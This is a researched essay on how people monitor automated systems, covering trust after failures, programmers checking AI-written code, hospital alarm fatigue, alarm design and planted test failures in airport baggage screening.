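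The third difference is that someone can replace the model. Shin gave 24 of the scenarios to three more powerful models. With the narrower instructions, GPT-5 mentioned the dangerous finding in none of its usable responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro in at most 9% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 83 to 96%. Shin compared different models, not successive versions of one, so the study doesn't measure the effect of an update. But it suggests that a hospital that switched from Opus to a cheaper model could suddenly lose many of these warnings, with no change in its instructions or in how the reports looked.

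The test-interval formula is little help here because it assumes a constant failure rate. An AI system needs a new test whenever someone changes the model or its instructions, even if the last test was yesterday. It may also need one when nobody has changed anything. Pendergrast and Pendergrast point out that a database that nobody updates describes the world only as it was at one time.

Shin's figures may not carry over to hospitals, because he used constructed text and had two language models judge the answers. In a pilot with real chest X-rays, models made similar omissions, but the judges disagreed too often for him to measure the rate. Newer models may do better or worse.

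The engineers' main remedy, checking without waiting for a sign of failure, still seems to work. Shin gave a second model GPT-4o mini's reports on 24 scenarios, along with the original descriptions, and asked it to flag any critical finding that the report had left out. GPT-4o mini had mentioned none of the 24 dangerous findings, and the second model caught them all. By the exact formula for clean records, catching 24 out of 24 is compatible with a miss rate as high as 12%. The second model also raised a false alarm on 3 of 24 scenarios that contained no such finding, which could mean a lot of extra reading in a busy clinic. The second model is itself a protective device with a hidden function, so someone would have to test it regularly on reports with a known omission.

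## How long does a visible failure keep people alert?

After an automated system fails visibly, its operators usually trust it less and watch it more closely. In some experiments the extra watching ended within minutes, and in one it lasted for two hours. How long it lasted seems to depend on what else the operators were doing and whether they knew what to check.

### How trust falls and recovers

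*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a 1992 experiment in which John Lee and Neville Moray measured how trust changed as people ran a simulated pasteurization plant. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, by hand or automatically, for 60 trials over three days, and rated their trust after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and fell sharply after each fault.

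Lee and Moray modelled trust on each trial as a function of trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. In a model like this, the effect of one fault fades gradually. If, for example, 70% of the lost trust carried over from each trial to the next, about half of the loss would remain after two trials and 8% after seven. In his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), Lee found that the effects of a fault on trust were spread over several trials, and that operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it.

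Yang and her colleagues studied more frequent failures. They had 75 people decide which of two pictures they had seen earlier, with advice from an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more than a correct one raised it, and trust fell further when the participant's final answer was also wrong. If this applies at work, a failure that someone catches in time will lower trust less than one that does damage, although both are equally good evidence that the machine can fail.

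### Is the first failure different?

Some researchers think people cope worst with a machine's first failure, because they have had no reason to expect one. Rovira and colleagues reported evidence for this "first-failure effect" in 2007, using a simulated military command task. Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000) reported evidence against it in *Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance*. Pilots in a simulator had to avoid another aircraft, using a display that predicted both flight paths but was occasionally wrong. The errors did some harm, but the pilots divided their attention fairly well between the predictions and the actual state of the aircraft.

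Those pilots knew how unreliable the predictions were, so the first error should not have surprised them much. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on what people expect. In a driving-simulator study, *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) similarly found that drivers' trust usually dipped after a malfunction and recovered during the drive, but did not dip among drivers who had received fuller information about the system.

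An early failure can also change how people check. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 engineering students the spacecraft life-support simulation, in which they could check an automated aid's diagnoses. The aid gave every student a wrong diagnosis at the end, after 5 or 20 correct ones. Half of the students had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. Two of those 44 accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44.

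The students' trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from the early failure, but they did not check less as it recovered. Over two hours, those who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. Neither figure changed significantly during the session.

The task made it easy to keep checking. A red light signaled each fault, the students had learned to diagnose faults by hand, and the researchers had told them to always verify the aid's diagnosis. Even the students who had seen no failure opened nearly all the readings. Operators who must decide for themselves when to check may not stay alert for as long.

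### Drivers who went back to their videos

In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 people make three 15-minute motorway drives in a simulated self-steering car. The drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet while the car drove, but they remained responsible for safety. They rated their trust eight times during each drive, on a scale from 1 to 7, and eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

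The first drive was sunny and uneventful. The second had heavy rain and poor visibility, and the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told drivers that half of their pay depended on their driving, though everyone received the full amount. Average trust fell from 5.72 on the first drive to 3.77 on the second. Manual takeovers rose from an average of 1.3 to 3.3 per driver, and the share of time drivers spent looking at the video fell from 42% to 27%. Everyone did the sunny drive first, but the order is unlikely to explain the result, because growing familiarity would probably have raised trust.

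On the third drive, the car swerved strongly into the next lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. Half of the drivers experienced this early in the drive and half late. Trust fell by about a third in both groups (31% and 35%), so it made no clear difference how long the car had worked properly on that drive before it swerved.

Among the 20 drivers whose car failed early, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve, and it recovered fully during the remaining ten minutes or so. These drivers watched the road more when the car began to fail, but the increase disappeared as quickly as it had come. By the end of the drive, they were watching no more than at the beginning.

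Trust took longer to recover than it had taken to fall, while monitoring rose and fell at about the same speed. Some drivers may have gone back to the video before they fully trusted the car again, but the researchers averaged monitoring over whole minutes, so we can't tell which came first. The students in the life-support simulation, by contrast, kept checking after their trust had returned.

A driver can feel a strong swerve and see when the car is driving straight again. Going back to the video is fairly reasonable if the next failure will be just as obvious. On the rainy drive, the reasons for caution were always there, which may be why drivers watched the road more on that drive as a whole.

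### Programmers and an AI agent's silent defects

The swerves were visible failures, so the driving study could not show whether one visible failure helps people find a later silent one. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made an automatic test fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, so the code passed the test but broke a stated requirement.

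Participants could read, edit and run the code, and question the agent. They had to pass the automatic test before handing in their work, but they were told in the instructions that the test covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results (39%). In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect, so their ratings would have been little help in finding the bad code. Time was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they did not, though they must have spent some of the extra time on the repair itself.

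Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these figures are rough. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than people with less.

The tasks came in two rounds of three, with one task of each kind in each round. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. This suggests that the visible failure made people suspicious for about one task, and that a single success was enough to reassure them.

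However, the figure of 1 in 11 (9%) comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and her colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. It is also lower than we would expect if the effect of a visible failure simply wore off. When the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round, participants fixed 39%, so their performance should have returned to about that level. Most of the gap between 50% and 9% is therefore the shortfall below 39%. A correct task might make people less careful than they were to begin with, but with six people, chance could also explain much of that shortfall.

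Across all tasks, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). This comparison is also flawed, because half of the "before" tasks were in the second round, when everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first. The study is therefore weak evidence about how long suspicion lasts, though it shows no sign of a large, lasting benefit from seeing the agent fail.

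### Checks that could not expose the defect

Most participants who missed a silent defect had checked the code. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did something beyond the required test. Often it was a generic check that was unlikely to find the problem, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own work.

In one task, the agent wrote a program to calculate how much each member of a club owed. The program was supposed to add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but it ignored refunds too. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily have revealed the mistake, and neither would a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge, because the code handled cancellations correctly. A test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would have revealed it, because the program would have given $50 instead of zero. A careful reader could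 also have found the mistake in the code.

This was the easiest of the six silent defects, and 9 of 12 participants fixed it. In the hardest, the program was supposed to merge overlapping class times in the same room, but it also merged classes that ran back to back. A test exposes this defect by having one class start the minute another ends. Only 1 of 12 participants fixed it, but the group's average confidence was still 4.08 out of 5.

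The 43 unfixed defects show where the checking broke down:

| What participants did | Unfixed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required test | 6 |
| Added only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

A reminder to check would have been directly relevant to only the first six cases. In the next 28, participants needed a better idea of what could be wrong. Many of their checks were like the hourly chart plot on the Royal Majesty, which took effort but could not reveal a GPS fault. The five cases of unrecognized evidence are closer to the second officer's mistake, because the participants had the relevant information in front of them but did not see what it meant.

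### Better checks after feedback

Between the two rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. They did extra checks in about 91% of these tasks in both rounds, so the improvement did not come from checking more often. In the second round, their checks produced evidence of the defect in 57% of tasks, up from 42%, and they recognized the defect in 54%, up from 31%.

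Feedback may have caused this improvement. One participant, who had thought all three solutions were good, learned that one had failed and concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Such suspicion is useful, but it was partly directed at the experimenters, and a programmer at work would not have that reason to be suspicious.

The improvement could also have come from practice. By the second round, participants had used the interface for three tasks and seen what kinds of requirements the tasks contained. Everyone received feedback, so no group had practice alone. Differences between tasks could also explain the improvement, because the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75%. The researchers varied which set of tasks came first, and the improvement remained after they adjusted for task difficulty. However, only about six people encountered each silent defect in each round.

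Feedback does not always change how people judge a machine. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, had 80 people decide whether images contained more orange or more blue, with advice from an automated assistant. Over 300 trials, the assistant's reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. Participants learned the correct answer after every trial, but their trust did not rise or fall with its reliability. Those whose assistant started out reliable trusted it more throughout.

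### Suspicion and knowing what to test

The feedback in the colour task could show people that the assistant had been wrong, but it gave them no new way to check its next answer. The programmers' feedback was of more practical use because it showed some of them that code could pass the required test and still be wrong, which gave them a reason to write their own tests.

A visible failure can even teach people to rely on automatic checks and alarms. In the programming study, the automatic test caught the obvious defects, such as code that returned nothing. A participant could reasonably have taken this as evidence that the test worked. One said that when the supplied checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct". The officers of the Royal Majesty had likewise learned from earlier GPS trouble to expect an alarm.

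Brief suspicion after a failure helps only if the next one comes soon. If a machine fails twice a year, ten minutes of extra attention after each failure will almost never coincide with another, unless the failures come in clusters. Knowing what to test can stay useful for longer. A programmer who has seen refunds go missing can test a charge with an equal refund on every later billing program, or add that case to the automatic tests so that nobody has to remember it.

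This may also be why the early failure had such a lasting effect in the life-support simulation. The students had spent about four hours learning the system and practising diagnosis by hand before they used the aid. When its first diagnosis was wrong, they already knew which readings to compare. Training with deliberate failures is meant to teach people, before a real failure occurs, both to doubt the automation and to check it.

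## Do alarms keep operators alert?

Operators become suspicious of a system after it fails, but the suspicion fades. With a good alarm, they should not need to stay suspicious, because it draws their attention when something goes wrong and leaves them free for other work the rest of the time. How well this works depends on what operators do when the alarm sounds and how much they relax when it is silent.

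### Responding to alarms and relying on silence

Researchers use "compliance" for the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, and "reliance" for the tendency to do nothing while it is silent. A nurse complies with a monitor's alarm by going to the bedside because it is beeping, and relies on it by staying at the desk because it isn't. In theory, false alarms should weaken only compliance, because they make each alarm less likely to be real, and misses should weaken only reliance, because they make silence less reassuring.

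Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who tracked a target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The gauge went out of range in 40 of 80 trials. Some students had no alarm and some had a perfect one. Others had an oversensitive alarm, which caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The rest had an insensitive alarm, which never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

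Students with the perfect alarm responded to real alarms in 0.41 seconds on average. Those with the oversensitive alarm took 1.69 seconds, probably because they checked the gauge first, and they still accepted about a third of the false alarms as real. Students with the insensitive alarm responded to real alarms about as fast as those with the perfect alarm, in 0.37 seconds. Because their alarm missed some failures, they also watched the gauge when it was silent, and they caught about 95% of the failures it missed.

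So far the theory holds, but false alarms also weakened reliance. The oversensitive alarm never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. Yet they tracked the target worse than students with the perfect alarm, even in trials when nothing went wrong and no alarm sounded. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no alarm. People may come to distrust the whole device because false alarms are obvious and annoying. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) found a similar pattern in people's behaviour but not in their stated confidence, so people may know that silence is trustworthy and still not act on it.

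The 95% catch rate is unusual. The insensitive alarm missed four failures in five, and the students knew that it would. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people supervised three automated displays that were right 70, 85 and 95% of the time. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, compared with about twice as often in the later experiment with nearly perfect automation. People also looked at the three displays about equally, although the worst made six times as many errors as the best. An unreliable alarm on one display may therefore affect how people treat the others.

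These results do not settle whether a designer should accept more false alarms or more misses. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave student pilots an alert for conflicting aircraft that was right 75% of the time. For every 80 aircraft, it made ten misses and ten false alarms in one experiment, and four misses and 16 false alarms in another. With more false alarms, the pilots complied with the alert less but judged conflicts more accurately and did better at a steering task. The version with more false alarms sounded for about half of the harmless aircraft, whereas the oversensitive alarm in the student experiment sounded in 80% of normal trials. An excess of false alarms may be worth having only if it is moderate.

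### Why most alarms about rare failures are false

In these experiments something went wrong about half the time. Real failures are much rarer, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose that a machine fails in one case in 1,000, and that its alarm detects 95% of failures and sounds falsely in 2% of normal cases. In 100,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm is silent |
|---|---|---|
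| Machine has failed | 95 | 5 |
| Machine is working | 1,998 | 97,902 |

Of the 2,093 alarms, 95 are real, or about one in 22. If the machine failed half the time, 98% of alarms from the same device would be real. There are failures in 5 of the 97,907 cases without an alarm, so silence lowers the chance that something is wrong from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000.

An operator who has answered 21 false alarms may be tempted to ignore the next one, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Ignoring it can be expensive. If a check costs $2 and has an even chance of preventing a $10,000 loss, it is worth about $227 after an alarm and about 25 cents when there is no alarm. In that case, the operator should check the machine after every alarm and at no other time. But this assumes that a check still costs only $2 when alarms arrive faster than anyone can answer them.

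The designer could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the alarm sounds. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory, cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would reduce detection from 95% to about 73%. About 42% of alarms would then be real, but the alarm would miss 27 failures in every 100,000 cases instead of five. Designers usually accept the false alarms because they expect a missed failure to do more harm. *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware* (Li, Li and Lyu, 2025) cites an American study in which 44% of air traffic conflict alerts and 61% of low-altitude warnings needed no action from the controller.

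The figure of 1 in 20,000 also assumes that the alarm works. If it has stopped working, as FirstEnergy's had in 2003, the chance of a failure when the alarm is silent is still 1 in 1,000. If the alarm is broken 5% of the time, like the smoke detector that its owner tests once a year, that chance is about 1 in 10,000. False alarms have one small benefit here, because their absence over a long period is a reason to test the alarm. A working alarm with a 2% false alarm rate has less than a 5% chance of staying silent through 150 normal cases.

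### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

In 2010 the American press reported the death of a hospital patient whose heart stopped after a monitor had sounded several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue, in which staff become desensitized to frequent alarms, had contributed to the death.

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm on 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco for 31 days. They counted 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent text messages. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bed. Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six types of serious heart rhythm disturbance and found that 88.8% were false. They did not check the other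 alarms, so that percentage does not apply to them.

Some of the noise came from the hospital's settings. The manufacturer had set alarms for a fast heartbeat, a slow heartbeat and atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm) to appear as silent messages, but the hospital had made them audible. Other alarms came from weaknesses in the software, which sometimes missed heartbeats that were too faint in some electrical signals but visible in others. Using all the available signals would have prevented some false alarms.

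Better sensors would solve only part of the problem, because many correct alarms require no action. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. In intensive care, about 76% of the alarms about a patient's condition were correct, but only 13% required treatment or consultation. Of the heart rate alarms there, 95% were correct, but only 1% required either response. On an ordinary ward, only 1% of alarms about a patient's condition required action.

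The nurses also responded more slowly when the same child had set off more needless alarms in the previous two hours. This fits alarm fatigue, but the study was too small to adjust for how busy each nurse was. The nurses may also have been prioritizing the alarms sensibly. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, describes a later, larger video study in which nurses took seven minutes on average to respond, but under a minute when the alarm mattered. They seem to have been good at predicting which alarms were important, perhaps because they knew the children, but that skill would help less in an emergency nobody expected.

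Evidence from emergency departments also suggests that staff can cope with many alarms. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm in 11 seconds, and an extra 128 alarms an hour added only about one second. Low-severity alarms took 132 seconds, and fewer than five extra alarms an hour added a second. Staff therefore seem to keep responding quickly to the most urgent alarms by letting the others wait. However, they may confirm an alarm without checking the patient.

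Hospitals can greatly reduce the number of alarms. *A team-based approach to reducing cardiac monitor alarms* (Dandoy, Davies and colleagues, 2014) describes a programme in which staff regularly reviewed each patient's alarm settings and stopped monitoring patients who no longer needed it. As staff followed the process more consistently, alarms fell from 180 to 40 per patient per day. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed.

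*Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (2018), a randomized trial on eight units of a children's hospital, had a less impressive result. Staff on four units received daily data on the patients with the most alarms and discussed how to reduce the alarms, for example by widening the limits or adding a short delay. These units had only two fewer alarms per patient per day than the other four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The children staff discussed had 97 fewer alarms a day than those they did not, but each unit discussed an average of less than one child a day, too few to change the total. Some of the 97-alarm difference may also have arisen because staff chose children when their alarms were unusually frequent and likely to fall anyway.

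Both studies counted alarms, so they don't show whether staff responded better to the remaining ones. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, reviewed 13 recent publications and found little direct evidence on how well staff watched their patients after such changes. They were also unsure whether the improvements last.

### Alarms with more than two states

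An on-off alarm sounds the same whether a failure is nearly certain or only faintly suspected. A graded alarm uses a different signal for each. In the base-rate example, the designer could use an urgent signal for the strongest evidence and a quieter one for the rest. The urgent signal would indicate a real failure about 42% of the time, and the quiet one about once in 87 times. The operator would still receive a signal for 95% of failures, but would need to respond immediately to only 173 of the 2,093 alarms.

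Experiments have not consistently found this benefit. Wickens and Colcombe cite a 1988 study by Sorkin and colleagues in which a graded alert helped people when their other task was difficult. In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, a three-level alert sped up pilots' responses when steering was easy and slowed them when it was hard. Overall, the three-level alert was no better than an ordinary on-off alert, perhaps because its levels differed too little in the information they gave pilots. In the second experiment, 71% of the top-level alerts were for real conflicts, almost the same as the 72% for the on-off alert, so pilots had no reason to trust the top level more.

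A display can also continuously show an automated aid's confidence level, which matters most when the aid gives bad advice. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches while ice formed on the aircraft. When an aid gave wrong information, pilots did worse than those without an aid, especially if the aid displayed a command instead of describing the aircraft's condition.

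McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a confidence display on 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid for handling ice. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence change as conditions changed. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, as operators need to do when the aid's advice is wrong.

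Sound can convey gradual change without the operator looking at a screen. A pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, can beep with every heartbeat at a pitch that falls as the oxygen level falls. The standard oxygen alarm at the San Francisco hospital sounded at 90%, so a fall from 99% to 91% would not have set it off. An anaesthetist listening to the beeps could have heard the pitch drop and looked for the cause. The beeping also stops if the device stops working, so its failure is easier to notice than that of a normally silent alarm.

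The method suits an operating theatre with one patient better than a ward with twenty, where the beeps would overlap and add to the noise. A listener may also get used to the sound and stop noticing it. People generally hear a change in pitch more easily than they can name a note, so someone who walks in after a slow decline may not realize the pitch is low. The sound therefore works best alongside a number on a screen and an ordinary alarm.

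### Explanations do not always help

Confidence displays are one form of what researchers call transparency, which means showing people what an automated system is doing and why. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency made people working with automation considerably more accurate and somewhat faster, on average. It also made them depend on the automation more, which helps only when the automation is right.

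Pharmer and colleagues' own confidence display had no clear effect. 56 students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions, using advice that was right for 24 of 32 turns. Half of the students also saw a confidence rating. That half followed 75.3% of the recommendations, compared with 72.2% for the others, and kept about the same distance from other ships. When the advice was wrong, they followed it 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the others. That difference could be chance, but a helpful rating would have made them follow wrong advice less often.

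The ratings may have been too vague to be useful. They ranged only from 65 to 80%, while the advice was right about 59% of the time on the hardest problems and every time on the easiest. A student who saw 78% could not tell that the advice was certain to be right. The instructor pilots also had a different task. They could watch how the aircraft responded and change their minds, but the students could not change course again after choosing a turn.

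An explanation given in advance seemed to work better. In an earlier experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students that the aid took the rules for avoiding collisions into account. When the aid correctly advised a left turn that went against those rules, students followed the advice 61% of the time, up from 48% in a previous study. They followed wrong advice 68% of the time, down from 85%. But the researchers had also changed the aid itself, so the improvement may not have come from the explanation alone.

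An explanation helps an operator catch errors only if it looks different when the system is wrong than when it is right. The dermatologists who gave up correct diagnoses did so after reading a language model's sources, which often seemed to support the wrong answer.

### Failures the alarm was not built to detect

An alarm has to detect a failure in time, and the operator then has to notice the alarm and respond correctly. Suppose the alarm detects 95% of failures, and the operator notices 95% of its signals and responds correctly to 80% of the ones he notices. Only 72% of failures would get the right response. A perfect sensor would raise this to 76%, but increasing correct responses from 80% to 95% would raise it to 86%. Training or a clearer message may therefore help more than a better sensor.

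Operators can miss even a signal designed to stand out. Li and colleagues mention that controllers missed a blinking warning before the runway collision at Haneda Airport in Japan. They distinguish controllers who never look at a warning from those who look at it without becoming aware of it. Making the warning more conspicuous may help the first group, but the second may need fewer competing tasks. Operators can also notice an alarm and do nothing useful about it, like the ship's crew who acknowledged repeated GPS alarms and carried on.

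None of these improvements helps with a failure that cannot set off the alarm. Suppose a tenth of the failures in the base-rate example are of this kind. Out of 100 failures, the alarm would miss those ten and another four or five, and a more sensitive alarm could catch only the four or five. The chance of a failure during silence would rise from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 6,800. The operator would probably not know about the increase, because failures of this kind leave no trace in the alarm's records.

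The Royal Majesty's position alarm had this weakness because it compared two positions that came from the same compass and speed readings. To find such a fault, someone has to check without being prompted and use evidence from sources the alarm doesn't use. People are less likely to do that when they have a good alarm. Students in Skitka's experiment, for example, overlooked events when their automated monitor didn't prompt them.

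## Does meeting failures, real or planted, keep people checking?

Employers usually try to get operators to check unprompted by giving them more practice or warning them that the machine can fail, but neither works well alone. In 2001, Singh and colleagues gave people an extra hour of practice at a flight simulation, but this didn't improve how well they monitored its automation. Practice makes people better at a task, but it gives them no reason to doubt a machine that never fails while they practise.

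*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Later evidence from one of its authors supports the conclusion about instructions. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) told all 88 students in the life-support simulation to verify every diagnosis, then questioned them as soon as they had accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong. Of the 11 who accepted it, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had just seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was much too low.

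In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, 11 of the 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to check it. People who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it did not. Telling people to check can therefore get them to open the right screens without getting them to compare the readings with the aid's diagnosis.

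### Training with deliberate failures

People check a machine more if they have seen it fail during training than if they have only been warned that it might. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people and a version of the life-support simulation. The computer recorded which readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis, and the researchers scored the checking from 0 (none of the necessary readings) to 1 (all of them).

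In a study reported by Manzey and colleagues, half of the participants received some wrong diagnoses from a diagnostic aid during training, while the others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked the aid more thoroughly, but still not completely. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, five people followed it, or 21% of all participants. With so few people, the percentage is only a rough estimate.

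*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a companion experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, shows that the benefit can be narrow. It used missed alarms in training instead of wrong diagnoses. The aid missed two of the ten training faults for half of the participants and none for the rest. Everyone was told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. They then worked for 100 minutes with 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

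People who had met missed alarms in training looked around more while the aid was silent, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14 for those who had only heard the warning. When the aid missed its first fault, 18% of the trained group also overlooked it, compared with 80% of the warned group. At the second missed fault, the rates were almost equal, at 18% and 22%. The warned group seems to have learned about as much from one missed alarm during the work as the trained group had from two in training, but most of the warned group had to overlook a fault to learn it. With about ten people in each group, these percentages could easily shift by 20 points or more.

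The training did not make people check diagnoses more. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings, and 74% of participants (17 of 23) followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. By then, everyone had been through two missed alarms in the same session, so even fresh evidence that the aid could miss a fault did not make them doubt its diagnosis. The same research group had found the reverse in 2006, when wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more but did not make them check for faults more while the aid was silent.

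This is partly sensible, since a device can be bad at detecting faults and good at identifying them. But it means that practice has to resemble the failure the operator will face. A ship's crew that has practised losing GPS with an alarm sounding has not practised noticing a receiver that switches to dead reckoning without one. Bahner and colleagues recommend training that includes a failure of every main function of the aid, though a course can include only the failures somebody has thought of.

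### Planted weapons in baggage scans

Real failures make people more alert. One regular user of AI told Dissanayake and colleagues that finding a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". This alertness often fades quickly, so some employers keep planting failures during the work itself. Airports do this on the largest scale, with a technique called threat image projection.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe threat image projection in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The system adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the scans of 1 to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had planted one. If it had, the screener inspects the same bag again without the planted image, in case the bag also contains a real weapon. If it had not, staff search the bag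 by hand or test it for traces of explosives. A screener who does not respond in time gets a message about the miss, according to Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

Under this procedure, a screener has to press the button before finding out whether a bomb is real or planted, so the first response to both is the same. This matters because real bombs are so rare that almost every one a screener sees will be planted, and the screener might otherwise start to treat them all as drills.

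Planted images make weapons seem less rare, and they also give screeners feedback, which the job otherwise seldom provides. But in experiments on spotting fake identity cards, *When experience does not promote expertise* found that telling people after each decision whether they had been right changed how readily they judged a card to be fake when one kind of card was rarer than the other, and it advises against feedback as a remedy. The airport system may avoid some of this problem because it sends no message when a screener correctly passes an ordinary bag.

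Whether planted images improve the detection of real weapons is harder to establish. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports a benefit in the laboratory from adding extra targets to a search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra targets did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people examine each image. But double screening is itself a remedy for missed targets, so planted targets could still help someone who works alone. An airport that plants images for every screener can't measure the effect from its own records, because it has no screeners without planted images to compare them with. Weapons also remain fairly rare even when some are planted. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, planted weapons were meant to appear in 2.9% of bags.

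There is better evidence that planted images measure performance. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million responses by 728 screeners over four years, along with the results of covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images were more likely to catch the real items, so the scores reflect more than skill at spotting fake ones.

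A fair score takes many images, because some planted weapons are much harder to see than others. Reliability here means the share of the variation between screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 adequate for a first indication, but strongly recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the individual. A standard formula predicts the reliability r₂ of a test k times as long as one with reliability r₁:

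r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

If scores based on 100 images have a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 images and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. If 2.9% of bags contain an image, a screener would have to inspect about 13,000 bags to reach 0.9. Reliability matters because the European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners according to their scores.

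Critics of the technique point out that some planted images look fake. A bomb may appear to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle in a tray where everything else is straight. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 professional screeners search 600 scans that other screeners had rated for such flaws. Odd angles made a weapon easier to find, while impossible positions made no clear difference.

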